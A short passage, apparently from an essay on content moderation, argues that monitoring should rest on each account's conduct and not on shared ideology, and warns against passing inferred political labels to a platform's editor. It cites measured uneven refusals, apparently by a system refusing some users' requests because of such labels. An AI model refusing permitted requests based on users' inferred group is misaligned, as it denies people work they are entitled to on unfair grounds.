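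Monitoring a known network is reasonable, even if all its members share an ideology. If 40 accounts post the same fake within minutes, or organise attacks on a mosque's staff in a shared channel, their conduct is the reason to monitor them. The team should record the evidence for each account and remove the account when that evidence no longer holds. It should also avoid adding people just because they agree with the network, and a repost alone is poor evidence that someone belongs to it.

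Group information does the most damage in decisions about individuals, such as whom to suspend, whose request to refuse and who may use a more powerful tool. A platform that labelled users by inferred politics and passed the label to its editor would invite the uneven refusals that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured. It would also let the worst offenders on the trusted side easily avoid scrutiny, since anyone can put a party slogan in a profile.
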